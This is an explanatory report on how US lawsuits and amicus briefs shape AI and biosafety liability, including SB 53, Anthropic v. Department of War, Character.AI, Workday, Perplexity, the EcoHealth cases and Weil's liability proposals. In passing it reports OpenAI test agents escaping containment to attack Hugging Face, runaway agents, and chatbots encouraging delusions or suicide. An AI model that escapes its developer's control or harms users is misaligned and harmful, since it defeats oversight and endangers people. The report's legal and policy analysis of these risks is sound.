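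SB 53 has better prospects than the climate report in some respects. Developers choose many of the details of their safety frameworks, and *X Corp.* suggests that a state can make a company publish policies it already has. Test results are also facts, so "The model completed 12 of 20 tasks that a bioweapon maker would need to do" is closer to an emissions figure than "we consider the risk of catastrophe low". The requirement to assess catastrophic risk, which the law itself defines, is harder to defend.

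If judges applied strict scrutiny, California could argue that preventing mass death is a much more compelling interest than informing investors. It would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. In the climate case, the judges suggested that California could encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly. The same reasoning could push a state to order AI safety measures instead of requiring companies to describe them. LASST called disclosure the lightest form of regulation, and many developers would probably agree if the alternative were a direct order.

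Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, connect disclosures to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the state's view of a disputed issue. They also warn that a badly written law can produce a precedent that endangers better laws. Amici who defend a law in court can no longer change its wording.

The climate ruling is not final. WilmerHale noted that one judge partly dissented and that further review was likely. The majority also left open whether *Zauderer* should apply, the question LASST wants the court to answer in xAI's case.

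### When a state stops defending its law

Colorado's dispute with xAI ended before amici could do much. xAI sued in April 2026 over a state law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The company argued that the law would make Grok reflect Colorado's views on fairness.

About two weeks later the Justice Department intervened in the case on xAI's side, becoming a party with its own claim. It argued that the law denied people equal protection, because companies had to avoid unequal results between groups but could still favour some groups to increase diversity.

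Colorado soon agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and the court paused the case. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one focused on telling people when AI affects an important decision about them. xAI and the Justice Department got much of what they wanted without a ruling on whether the old law was constitutional.

A safety group that wanted to keep such a case going could also try to intervene. But judges often assume that a state represents its own side well enough, and a private group needs its own standing to appeal if the state decides not to. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the sponsors of California's ban on same-sex marriage lacked standing to appeal in the state's place. Most safety groups would face the same obstacle.

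In July 2026, xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. Even an excellent brief about the victims of such images would have had little bearing on the delay.

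### Anthropic v. Department of War

Anthropic's case reversed the usual positions, because a company was defending limits on its AI and the government wanted them removed. Anthropic barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused in February 2026. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military.

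Anthropic sued in March, arguing mainly that officials had punished it for stating its position publicly, which the First Amendment forbids. It did not claim that the military had to accept its terms, since the department could have ended the contract and bought AI from somebody else.

More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in their personal capacities, and neither company joined the brief. OpenAI had just made its own agreement with the department. Microsoft, however, filed a brief as a company.

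The employees argued that the limits developers set are an important safeguard while no law governs these uses of AI. They said that punishing Anthropic would discourage people across the industry from talking openly about AI's risks. Because they worked for Anthropic's competitors, their support was hard to dismiss as self-interest. They offered a view of the whole industry, whereas the former OpenAI employees in *Musk v. OpenAI* gave an account of disputed events inside one company.

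Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, finding that the company would probably prove unlawful retaliation. She quoted an amicus brief that called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder", and she added that they might not be murder but would cripple Anthropic. The phrase made her point more vivid, but her legal conclusion depended on what officials had said and done.

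Anthropic had less success in Washington, where it challenged a separate supply-chain designation made under another statute. On 8 April the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a conflict than to one company's financial losses.

Supporting Anthropic protected its freedom to refuse dangerous work, but the company could still drop its limits on surveillance or weapons at any time, and its competitors did not have to adopt them. A successful defence of AB 2013 protects a rule that xAI and its competitors must follow whether or not they agree with it.

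The two positions are also in tension. If an advocate tells one court that the First Amendment protects Anthropic from the government, xAI may quote that argument in another. The cases are different enough to reconcile the positions, since punishing a company for criticism differs from requiring it to list its data sources. But an advocate would need to keep the argument for Anthropic narrow and avoid suggesting that every rule about AI violates its developer's freedom of speech.

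Human rights groups filed a brief supporting neither party and criticised both. They had room to criticise Anthropic, which objected to mass surveillance of Americans but not to all foreign intelligence work, and opposed fully autonomous weapons but not military AI in general. In a brief like this, groups can tell a judge that people outside the contract have rights at stake, without vouching for Anthropic. But the brief is harder for a judge to use when deciding whether to grant an injunction, because the groups may want protections that neither party requested.

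## Can lawsuits over ordinary harms set rules for catastrophic ones?

A mother whose son died after confiding in a chatbot can easily show the personal injury that Tamlyn Hunt lacked, and so can a job applicant rejected by a computer program. To decide their cases, a judge may have to answer questions that would also come up after a disaster, such as who is responsible for what an AI agent does. Safety advocates hope these answers will accumulate, so that AI companies know long before a catastrophe what they would have to pay for.

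Courts have set broad rules in ordinary injury cases before. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wooden wheel on a new car collapsed and injured the driver, who had bought the car from a dealer. New York's highest court let him sue the manufacturer even though he had no contract with it. Other states adopted the rule, and judges later applied it to products that did not exist in 1916.

### Is a chatbot's output a product or protected speech?

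Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was fourteen when he killed himself in February 2024, after months of talking to AI characters on Character.AI. Garcia sued, claiming the app was a defective product. The defendants answered that the First Amendment protected the app's output as speech. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) records that they compared the chats to conversations with video game characters. If courts accepted that defence, it might also protect a developer whose chatbot had taught somebody to make a biological weapon.

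On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in central Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report carried by MTSU, a Tennessee university. She also held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* emphasized the words "at this stage", which left Conway free to rule differently later. Mealey's, in *Judge* (2025), overstated the ruling by reporting that the outputs "are not protected speech".

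Free-speech advocates objected even to the cautious version. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory and points to decades of decisions in which the First Amendment barred similar claims against other media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also disagrees with her. The critics have a point, because people use chatbots to get information and opinions, much as they use books.

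Conway's ruling on product liability was narrower and may last longer. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about how it worked, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about ideas the characters expressed. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case brought by two people who became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be.

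That line complicates lawsuits over some catastrophic risks. If a chatbot explains how to make a virus, its answer is a lot like the contents of a book, so a victim would do better to sue over the safeguards the developer left out. The speech defence is much weaker if an AI agent breaks into a power company's computers, because the victim is complaining about a break-in rather than an idea.

Conway also let Garcia pursue claims against Google for its alleged role in developing the technology. Many AI products run on another company's model, so victims of a disaster would probably want to sue both companies, and the model's developer would often have more money.

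### Who is responsible for what an AI agent does?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through hiring software made by Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday argued that discrimination law did not cover a company that only supplied software.

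In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, who later granted Anthropic's injunction against the Department of War, let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. "Agent" here has its traditional legal meaning, someone who acts for another, and refers to Workday rather than its software. Employers had allegedly given Workday the job of rejecting candidates, whereas a spreadsheet only sorts names by an employer's own criteria. Lin saw no reason to treat software's decisions differently from a person's, because doing so would let employers escape the law by automating them. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had supported the agent theory in an amicus brief, as AI Standard of Care's *Agentic AI Liability* notes. In May 2025 Lin let Mobley pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of applicants nationwide aged forty or over.

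*Mobley* makes it harder for an AI company to argue that it merely sold a tool. But Lin's reasoning depends on an employer having delegated a task, and nobody delegates what an AI agent does after it escapes its developer's control. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains the usual tests for whether an agent had authority to act. A person has given actual authority if, for example, they gave the agent a command, switched on a permission or repeatedly let it do the same kind of task. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act. Neither test would help a hospital if a runaway agent destroyed its records, so the hospital would have to show that the developer was careless or had broken a specific law.

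Tyler Whitmer's brief on AI agents was almost certainly filed in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The Berkman Klein Center mentioned the brief without naming the case, but Law360 lists a friend-of-the-court brief from "Legal Advocates, et al." among the papers on Amazon's request for a preliminary injunction. The list does not show which side the brief supported.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store, and accused it of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. A trial judge granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026.

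The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order against Perplexity on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The judges considered Perplexity's assistant a tool. Because the user's own browser contacted Amazon, they concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They said that a brief from EFF, a digital-rights group, described the system most clearly. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The trial is set for 27 September 2027, according to MLex's *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*.

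This could still help safety advocates, even though the developer escaped responsibility. If an AI agent is only a tool, someone must be using it, and when a developer runs its own tests, the user is the developer. LASST could argue this in its suit over the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's test agents had no customer giving them orders. The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to California's anti-hacking statute, on which LASST's suit appears to rest, although state judges are free to read that statute differently. LASST would still have to show that the access was knowing.

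The decision is also worrying because it lets a developer reduce its legal exposure by routing an agent's actions through customers' computers, without making the agent any safer. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, including for carelessness, which is the question catastrophe victims would most need answered.

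### When is research dangerous enough for strict liability?

LASST tried to use the COVID-19 cases to preserve strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for dangerous biological research. The trial judge in *McKinniss* had called laboratory accidents rare and held that reasonable care could remove any risks and that the value of the research outweighed them.

LASST responded with a brief from epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, molecular biologist Alina Chan and biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos. All three had served on a task force of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and their brief relied on the task force's report. They argued that laboratory accidents are more common than people think, that advancing technology makes them more likely, and that the dangers of some experiments almost certainly outweigh the benefits. LASST itself holds that laboratories should face strict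 liability when they work on potential pandemic pathogens at too low a safety level.

The appeals judges never considered the brief. In *McKinniss v Ecohealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), issued on 12 March, the New York Appellate Division refused LASST and the experts leave to file it and gave no reason.

LASST, Lipsitch and Lentzos did get a brief into a widow's federal lawsuit against EcoHealth Alliance. The Second Circuit's *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance* (2025) lists them as amici, but the judges ruled for EcoHealth without discussing their brief. As part of their reasoning, the judges cited the value of biomedical research and the possibility of removing the risk with reasonable care, which LASST had hoped to prevent. The damage is limited because the decision is a summary order, which sets no precedent.

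A state appeals court soon chose a narrower ground in *Golden v. EcoHealth Alliance*. On 30 September 2025, the judges held that EcoHealth had only paid for research at the Wuhan laboratory and had no control over it (FindLaw, *Golden v. EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*). New York's highest court refused in May 2026 to review that part of the decision (New York Court of Appeals, *Golden v EcoHealth Alliance Inc*, 2026). A future victim can therefore still argue that a laboratory which carries out such experiments itself should face strict liability. This is roughly the opening LASST wanted, but it had no apparent role in the case, and nothing suggests that its briefs influenced the outcome.

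Judges usually weigh six factors to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The table combines the reasons in *McKinniss* and *Heath* and compares them with the training of a highly capable AI model.

| Factor | Virus research, according to the judges | Training a highly capable AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | Low | Experts disagree, but OpenAI's reported losses of control over its agents would help a plaintiff |
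| Severity of harm | Not great | Possibly worse than a pandemic |
| Whether reasonable care removes the risk | It does | Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will behave safely |
| How common the activity is | Common | Over a billion people use AI, but few companies train the most capable models |
| Suitability of the place | A laboratory is suitable | The location of a data centre has little effect on the danger |
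| Value to the community | Very high | Also high |

The third factor can work against plaintiffs who also allege carelessness. Susan Heath blamed EcoHealth for poor oversight, and the judges took this as an admission that better oversight would have made the research safe. Someone who accuses OpenAI of inadequate testing could face the same argument. Plaintiffs may plead negligence and strict liability as alternatives, but for strict liability they would need evidence that some danger remains however carefully a developer tests.

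### Damages for a near miss

Strict liability still cannot fully compensate victims when nobody is left to sue, or when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes charging companies for such risks in advance. He would combine strict liability with punitive damages, which a court can add to a victim's compensation. If an AI system caused a small harm in a way that could have been disastrous, the developer would also pay for the risk of disaster.

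Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The expected harm from the release is one millionth of that, or $80 billion. A court can make the developer pay for this risk only if the model causes a smaller harm and somebody survives to sue. If that happens after one such release in 100, the damages must be 100 times the expected harm, or $8 trillion, for the developer's average payment per release to be $80 billion.

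The difficulty is that no company has $8 trillion. The table shows what would happen to a company worth $800 billion.

| Releases that lead to a near miss | Damages needed in each case | Share of the $80 billion expected harm the company would bear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $800 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | $8 trillion | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | 1% |

Once a judgment is large enough to bankrupt a company, a judgment ten times larger costs the shareholders nothing more. The threat of liability is therefore weakest for the dangers that give the least warning. Weil acknowledged to a commenter that his framework would not work very well if developers expected few near misses, or "warning shots".

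This is why he also wants legislators to make developers buy insurance before they train or release a powerful model. A company would pay the premium whether or not anything went wrong. If an insurer estimated a 1 in 100 chance of an $8 trillion judgment, a fair premium would be $80 billion, again equal to the expected harm. Developers who underestimated the danger would also have to persuade an insurer to cover them, and the insurer might not underestimate it.

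But Weil said in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that current policies stop at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. At the same odds, a fair premium for that much cover is only $100 million. If legislators demanded full cover, no developer could release the model until it had convinced insurers that the risk was far smaller. If they demanded only what insurers now sell, the developer would pay for about 0.1% of the expected harm.

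The proposal has legal problems too. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, Weil's formula would produce an award 800,000 times that amount. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. A 1993 decision gives Weil some support. The Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victims millions. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limits.

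Jurors would also need to estimate the risk, and lowering the estimate from one in a million to one in ten million would cut the damages by 90%. Weil replies that jurors need only be right on average. He also says they would estimate only the risk this developer should have seen in this model at release, not the overall chance of extinction from AI. That question is more manageable than the one Stuart Russell's excluded opinion raised in *Musk v. OpenAI*, though experts would still have little data.

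Developers might also prevent embarrassing small failures without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. A filter that catches clumsy hacking attempts could still miss skilful ones by a more capable agent. To address this, Weil proposes increasing punitive damages only where the precautions that would have stopped the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

### The case for better negligence rules

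Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil thinks victims would struggle to prove this, because they must name a precaution that would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Courts already apply a similar rule to products that malfunction. Ramakrishnan would also let people recover for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

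That rule would suit a lawsuit over an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A jury could ask what a careful developer would have done to contain its agents, and nobody would need to estimate the probability of extinction.

Opponents of strict liability add that everyone can see why blasting with dynamite is dangerous, while experts still disagree about the dangers of advanced AI. They also think it unfair to make a developer pay after it has taken every reasonable precaution, and would rather make the developer prove that it was careful. Judges have worked out technical safety duties before, with help from experts, for complicated products such as chainsaws. Legislators may also find such duties easier to accept than strict liability. The European Commission chose a fault-based approach for its 2022 draft law on AI liability, but withdrew the draft in 2025.

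The main disagreement is about risks that remain after a developer has done everything reasonable. According to Weil, current negligence law does not count deciding not to build a system as a reasonable precaution. A developer could therefore follow every accepted practice, release a model that still carried a small risk of catastrophe, and owe nothing for taking that risk. Strict liability would give it a financial reason to wait for better safety methods. Negligence rules look better for the accidents courts are likely to see soon, because judges could adopt them in small steps, but they deal poorly with dangers that no known precaution removes.

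### What may not carry over

Many ordinary cases end before they can set a rule. Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed Conway's order, so no other judge has to follow it.

A company can also fix the problem raised in a lawsuit without addressing larger dangers. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT weeks after the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued it over his death. Those changes may save lives, but they would not stop an adult from using a chatbot to plan an attack or keep an AI agent inside its test environment.

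Even a firm precedent may apply poorly to a disaster. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at up to 123 miles per hour. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* cites the case as proof that a pure software feature can lead to liability. The Ninth Circuit only let the lawsuit proceed, but its decision helped later plaintiffs argue that software can have a dangerous design. Snap's feature had one maker and an obvious link to fast driving. In an AI-assisted attack, a criminal would have made the final decision, perhaps using a model that several companies had modified, and each company could blame the others.

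The COVID-19 cases show that the size of a disaster can defeat a claim. The *Golden* judges rejected the public nuisance claim because private plaintiffs need an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and the virus had hurt everyone it infected in the same way. They also held that a general duty to society was not enough for negligence. In *Heath*, the appeals judges cited the fear of unlimited liability to an indeterminate number of people. An AI company could cite both decisions against claims from millions of victims, so a rule that protects one injured customer might not protect a whole population.

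### What lawsuits have changed

Lawsuits over ordinary harms have still had effects beyond setting precedent. Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products while grieving parents were suing them, though bad publicity and pressure from legislators also pushed them to do so. Documents from a lawsuit can also be used outside court. Megan Garcia attached papers from her case, including the complaint and the company's motion to dismiss, to her US Senate testimony in September 2025 (Garcia, 2025). The next month, California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by violations sue.

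State attorneys general have since made similar complaints. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Liability* (June 2026), Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist of the federal consumer finance agency, discusses their role and her call to hold AI companies liable. Florida sued OpenAI that month, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

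A settlement in these cases could achieve more than a private one, because an attorney general can insist on making it a court order that the state can enforce. The order could require safety testing for years, but it would bind only OpenAI.

The claim that OpenAI misled people about safety also carries over most easily to catastrophic risk. If a company may not exaggerate how safe its chatbot is for children, it is hard to see why it could exaggerate how well it contains its agents. Rob Bonta's November suit over the Hugging Face attack already accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing. A company could protect itself by promising less, but SB 53 limits that option in California by requiring a safety framework. The law also bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

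## How do lawyers choose cases, and do their briefs change decisions?

LASST is too small to join most of the lawsuits that now raise questions about AI, so its lawyers have to decide which ones are worth entering. Political scientists have studied for decades whether amicus briefs affect judges' decisions, mostly at the US Supreme Court.

### Finding a case and writing the brief

Lawyers begin with dockets, the running lists of everything that happens in each case. LASST follows rulings on AI and biosafety partly to spot cases where a brief might help and partly to find precedents for its own lawsuits. It also requests public records under the federal Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws. A company's letters to a regulator might show what the company knew about a danger. Agencies often take months to answer and can withhold trade secrets, so lawyers benefit from sending requests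 long before they need the documents.

Once they pick a case, the lawyers look for amici whom a judge would trust on the subject. For the COVID-19 cases, LASST recruited virologists, epidemiologists and public health specialists. Experts who sign a brief put their reputations behind it, so they will want to check every claim. A large coalition, like the one behind LASST's brief in *xAI v. Bonta*, takes longer to agree on wording.

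In a federal appeal, an amicus must normally file within seven days of the main brief of the party it supports. Few lawyers could write a good brief and sign up a coalition in a week, so amici usually start drafting before they have seen the party's arguments. They talk to the party's lawyers to learn which points the party will cover and where it could use help. The rules allow this, but the amicus must tell the court if the party's lawyers wrote any of the brief or if the party helped to pay for it.

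### The filing rules

Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure governs amicus briefs in the federal appeals courts. Trial courts have no national equivalent.

| | Federal appeals court | Federal trial court |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Consent of all parties, or leave from the court | Usually leave from the judge |
| Length | Half the limit for a party's main brief, so normally 6,500 words | Up to the judge or local rules |
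| Deadline | Seven days after the main brief of the party supported | Up to the judge or local rules |
| Disclosure | Whether a party or its lawyers wrote or paid for the brief, and who else gave money for it | Up to the judge or local rules |

The federal government and the states can file a friend-of-the-court brief in a federal appeal without permission, according to Counsel Stack's *Rule 29*. Everyone else needs the parties' consent or the court's permission. According to the Legal Information Institute's *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*, a group asking the court for permission must submit the proposed brief with its request and explain its interest and why the brief is desirable and relevant. A group can therefore write a full brief and still have it refused. This happened to LASST in New York's state courts, which have their own rules.

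Parties in federal appeals usually consent to amicus briefs. The judges and lawyers who draft the federal appellate rules once proposed requiring every private amicus to ask the court for permission to file. They backed down after receiving more than 400 comment letters, including objections from both plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers, according to legal press coverage quoted in *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025).

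The drafters also tried to tighten the rules on disclosing who funds a brief. A group must currently name anyone who gave money for a brief, except its own members. Donors who support LASST's work in general can stay anonymous. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, the drafting committee's chair, Judge Allison Eid (2026), describes a proposal to make groups also name any member who had joined within the past year and given more than $100 for a brief. This would have stopped donors from joining a group just to hide a payment, but it might also have discouraged people from supporting briefs. The committee dropped the proposal in April 2026 by five votes to one and asked for approval of the remaining changes in June. Under the federal rulemaking timetable, those changes cannot take effect before December 2027.

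Eid's committee is also drafting a rule on outsiders who want to join an appeal as parties. Under the working draft, an interest in the precedent would not be enough to join. Groups with no other stake, which include most strategic litigants, should file an amicus brief instead.

Minutes attached to Eid's report describe amicus briefs in trial courts as rare, but prominent AI cases are an exception. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Judge Sidney Stein accepted 56 of them on 6 November 2026 in the copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The filers included publishers, libraries, technology companies and the filmmaker Ken Burns. A safety group filing alongside so many others would need to say something unusual.

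### How one group chose its priorities

The most detailed account of how lawyers concerned with catastrophic risk set priorities comes from John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver. In a three-year study, Bliss interviewed 53 people and attended more than twenty conferences and workshops. He also observed the Legal Priorities Project for five months in 2021 and 2022, sitting in on 59 online meetings.

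To choose a problem to work on, the Project's staff first compared how many people each problem might affect and how badly, whether others were neglecting it, and whether anyone could do much about it. They then worked backwards from their end goal. In one internal document, that goal was to safeguard humanity's long-term potential. The staff admitted this was "far too vague to guide our decision-making", but they could derive intermediate steps from it. Policymakers would first have to know and value research on catastrophic risk, so the Project needed relationships with policymakers, and to build those it needed contacts in organisations that already lobbied them.

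The staff also compared each plan with doing nothing. Before commenting on a proposed United Nations declaration on future generations, they debated at length whether their input would change the text and what else they could do with the time. Public interest lawyers are seldom so systematic. Bliss cites an earlier survey in which only 14% of public interest law organisations had an extensive formal process for making decisions. If lawyers compared filing an amicus brief with doing nothing, they would give the brief no credit for an argument that the party was going to make anyway.

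Bliss's subjects distinguished direct effects, such as what a court order makes a company do, from indirect ones. Even a defeat can raise public awareness of a danger, attract donors and recruits, or give advocates more bargaining power. LASST reasons similarly, saying that Encode's brief in *Musk v. OpenAI* recast the restructuring as a question of AI safety and set off public campaigning against it. The judge never cited the brief, so most of its value would have to come from such indirect effects.

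Indirect effects are real but easy to claim after a loss, because almost any loss gets some publicity. A group could make such claims more credible by writing down beforehand what it expected a brief to achieve.

The method depends on guesses that nobody can check, because if no catastrophe happens, there is no way to tell whether the lawyers prevented one. It also doesn't necessarily lead to litigation. While Bliss was observing, the Project hired a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to work on strategic litigation, but the team later moved towards advising on laws and regulations.

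Bliss was close to the people he studied. He kept attending the Project's meetings after his formal observation ended, joined its strategy discussions and generally agreed that the risks matter. He showed the staff a draft and acknowledged that his rapport with them probably influenced some of his interpretations. His study is good evidence of how one organisation deliberated but weaker evidence that it chose well. The study also predates most of the AI cases, and LASST may choose cases differently.

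### Do amicus briefs change outcomes?

*The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (Kearney and Merrill, 2000) examined all 6,141 cases that the Court heard in its terms from 1946 to 1995. It recorded who won each case and how many amicus briefs supported the petitioner, who asks the Court to overturn a ruling, and the respondent, who defends it. Petitioners won 60% of the time when nobody filed an amicus brief.

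Petitioners won at close to the baseline rate when amicus briefs supported them. When briefs supported respondents, petitioners won about 53% of the time, seven percentage points below the baseline. The differences were larger in cases where only one side had amici and the federal government took no part.

| Briefs for one side, with none for the other | Change in petitioner's win rate when the briefs backed the petitioner | Change when they backed the respondent |
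|---|---|---|
| One | About +7 points (204 cases) | About −15 points (155 cases) |
| Two | About +19 points (61 cases) | About −24 points (53 cases) |
| Three or more | About +9 points (41 cases) | Almost none (40 cases) |

The figures for three or more briefs were not statistically significant. Kearney and Merrill thought the best explanation was that a good brief supplies law or facts the party's own lawyers missed. Petitioners tend to have excellent lawyers because it is so difficult to persuade the Court to take a case, so respondents have more to gain from outside help. There may be little left to add after one or two briefs, but Kearney and Merrill thought a more likely explanation for the results with three or more was that many briefs are filed in famous cases, where the justices' own convictions matter more.

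None of this proves that the briefs changed anyone's vote, because interest groups choose which cases to enter. If they prefer cases that their side is already likely to win, briefs will correlate with victories even if no justice reads them. Selection can also hide real influence, because good briefs on opposite sides may cancel each other out. Kearney and Merrill found that the two sides usually attracted similar numbers of briefs, perhaps because each group feared what its rivals would file. A researcher would have to assign briefs to cases at random to separate influence from selection, and no court is likely to allow that.

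Kearney and Merrill found that the federal government's amicus briefs were associated with a 17% increase in success for petitioners and 26% for respondents. But the government has advantages that a nonprofit lacks. The Court often invites it to file, the justices trust its lawyers to state the law accurately, and they may also worry about whether the executive will carry out their decisions.

In later research, Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) still say it is clear that the side with more amici is more likely to win, other things being equal, but they doubt that every group carries the same weight. Researchers also disagree about how the briefs work. *Friends of the Court* tests two competing explanations, that the briefs show the justices how many people a decision will affect and that they supply useful information. LASST would want many signatories if the first explanation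 were right, and better evidence if the second were.

Most AI cases are in lower courts, where there is less evidence on whether briefs change decisions. The political scientists Paul Collins and Wendy Martinek found that in federal appeals courts, amicus briefs helped the party bringing the appeal but made no detectable difference for its opponent. Kearney and Merrill found the opposite pattern in the Supreme Court. Most appeals fail, while most Supreme Court petitioners win, so in both settings briefs seem to help the side that usually loses. There is much less research on trial courts, where Encode filed its brief.

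Counting wins also ignores the judges' reasoning, which mattered more to LASST in *McKinniss* than the result did. Some researchers now use computers to compare the wording of briefs and opinions. This is a more direct test of whether briefs influence judges, although a judge may have taken the same phrase from a party. *What Social Science Can Teach Us Regarding Briefing* describes an analysis of thousands of briefs that correctly predicted a 2023 voting rights ruling that surprised most commentators. Briefs can therefore help to predict decisions, but perhaps only because they reveal which side has the stronger case.

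Based on the numbers, a group with little money may do better to file in obscure appeals where no one else has filed a friend-of-the-court brief for its side. Famous cases offer more publicity, and so more of the indirect effects that Bliss's subjects valued, but an extra brief probably affects the ruling less.

### What judges find useful

In 1997 Richard Posner, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote that the vast majority of the amicus briefs he had read in sixteen years had not helped. Most came from a party's allies and repeated the party's arguments, which in effect let the party exceed its page limit. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) proposed adding a milder version of this complaint to Rule 29. The draft says that a brief may help the court if it raises something relevant that the parties have not, and that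 any other brief is a burden.

*Amicus curiae and the role of information at the Supreme Court* (1997) found that the justices were much less likely to adopt arguments from friend-of-the-court (amicus) briefs that contained only points missing from the parties' briefs. One reason is that courts generally decline to decide issues that only an amicus has raised. There are famous exceptions, such as *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), in which the Supreme Court barred state prosecutors from using illegally seized evidence, a step that only an amicus, the American Civil Liberties Union, had urged.

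The safest course is to address an issue the party has already raised and add what its lawyers lack, such as a technical explanation, an overlooked precedent or the likely effect of a ruling on other industries. EFF's brief in *Amazon v. Perplexity* is a good example. Academics may have an advantage in this. Feldman (2026) reports in *The Rise of Scholars' Amicus Briefs* that the Supreme Court is citing more of their briefs, including six in its 2022 abortion decision. But a citation doesn't necessarily mean a brief succeeded, since Kearney and Merrill found that briefs the Court cited were no more likely than others to support the winning side.

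### Who is the client?

Even when a lawyer takes a case to advance a cause, the client sets the goals of the case and decides whether to settle. This rule comes from the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most US states base their professional rules. The Model Rules also require a lawyer whose own commitments might seriously limit the representation to get the client's informed consent in writing, and they prohibit a donor who pays the fees from interfering with the lawyer's judgment.

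If an AI company offers a bereaved mother a generous settlement a month before an appeal that could set a national precedent, her lawyer may explain what the cause would lose if she settled, but must tell her about the offer and accept her decision. The Model Rules also call a lawyer a "public citizen" with a special responsibility for the quality of justice. Bliss points out that this language is only aspirational, so it doesn't justify overriding her.

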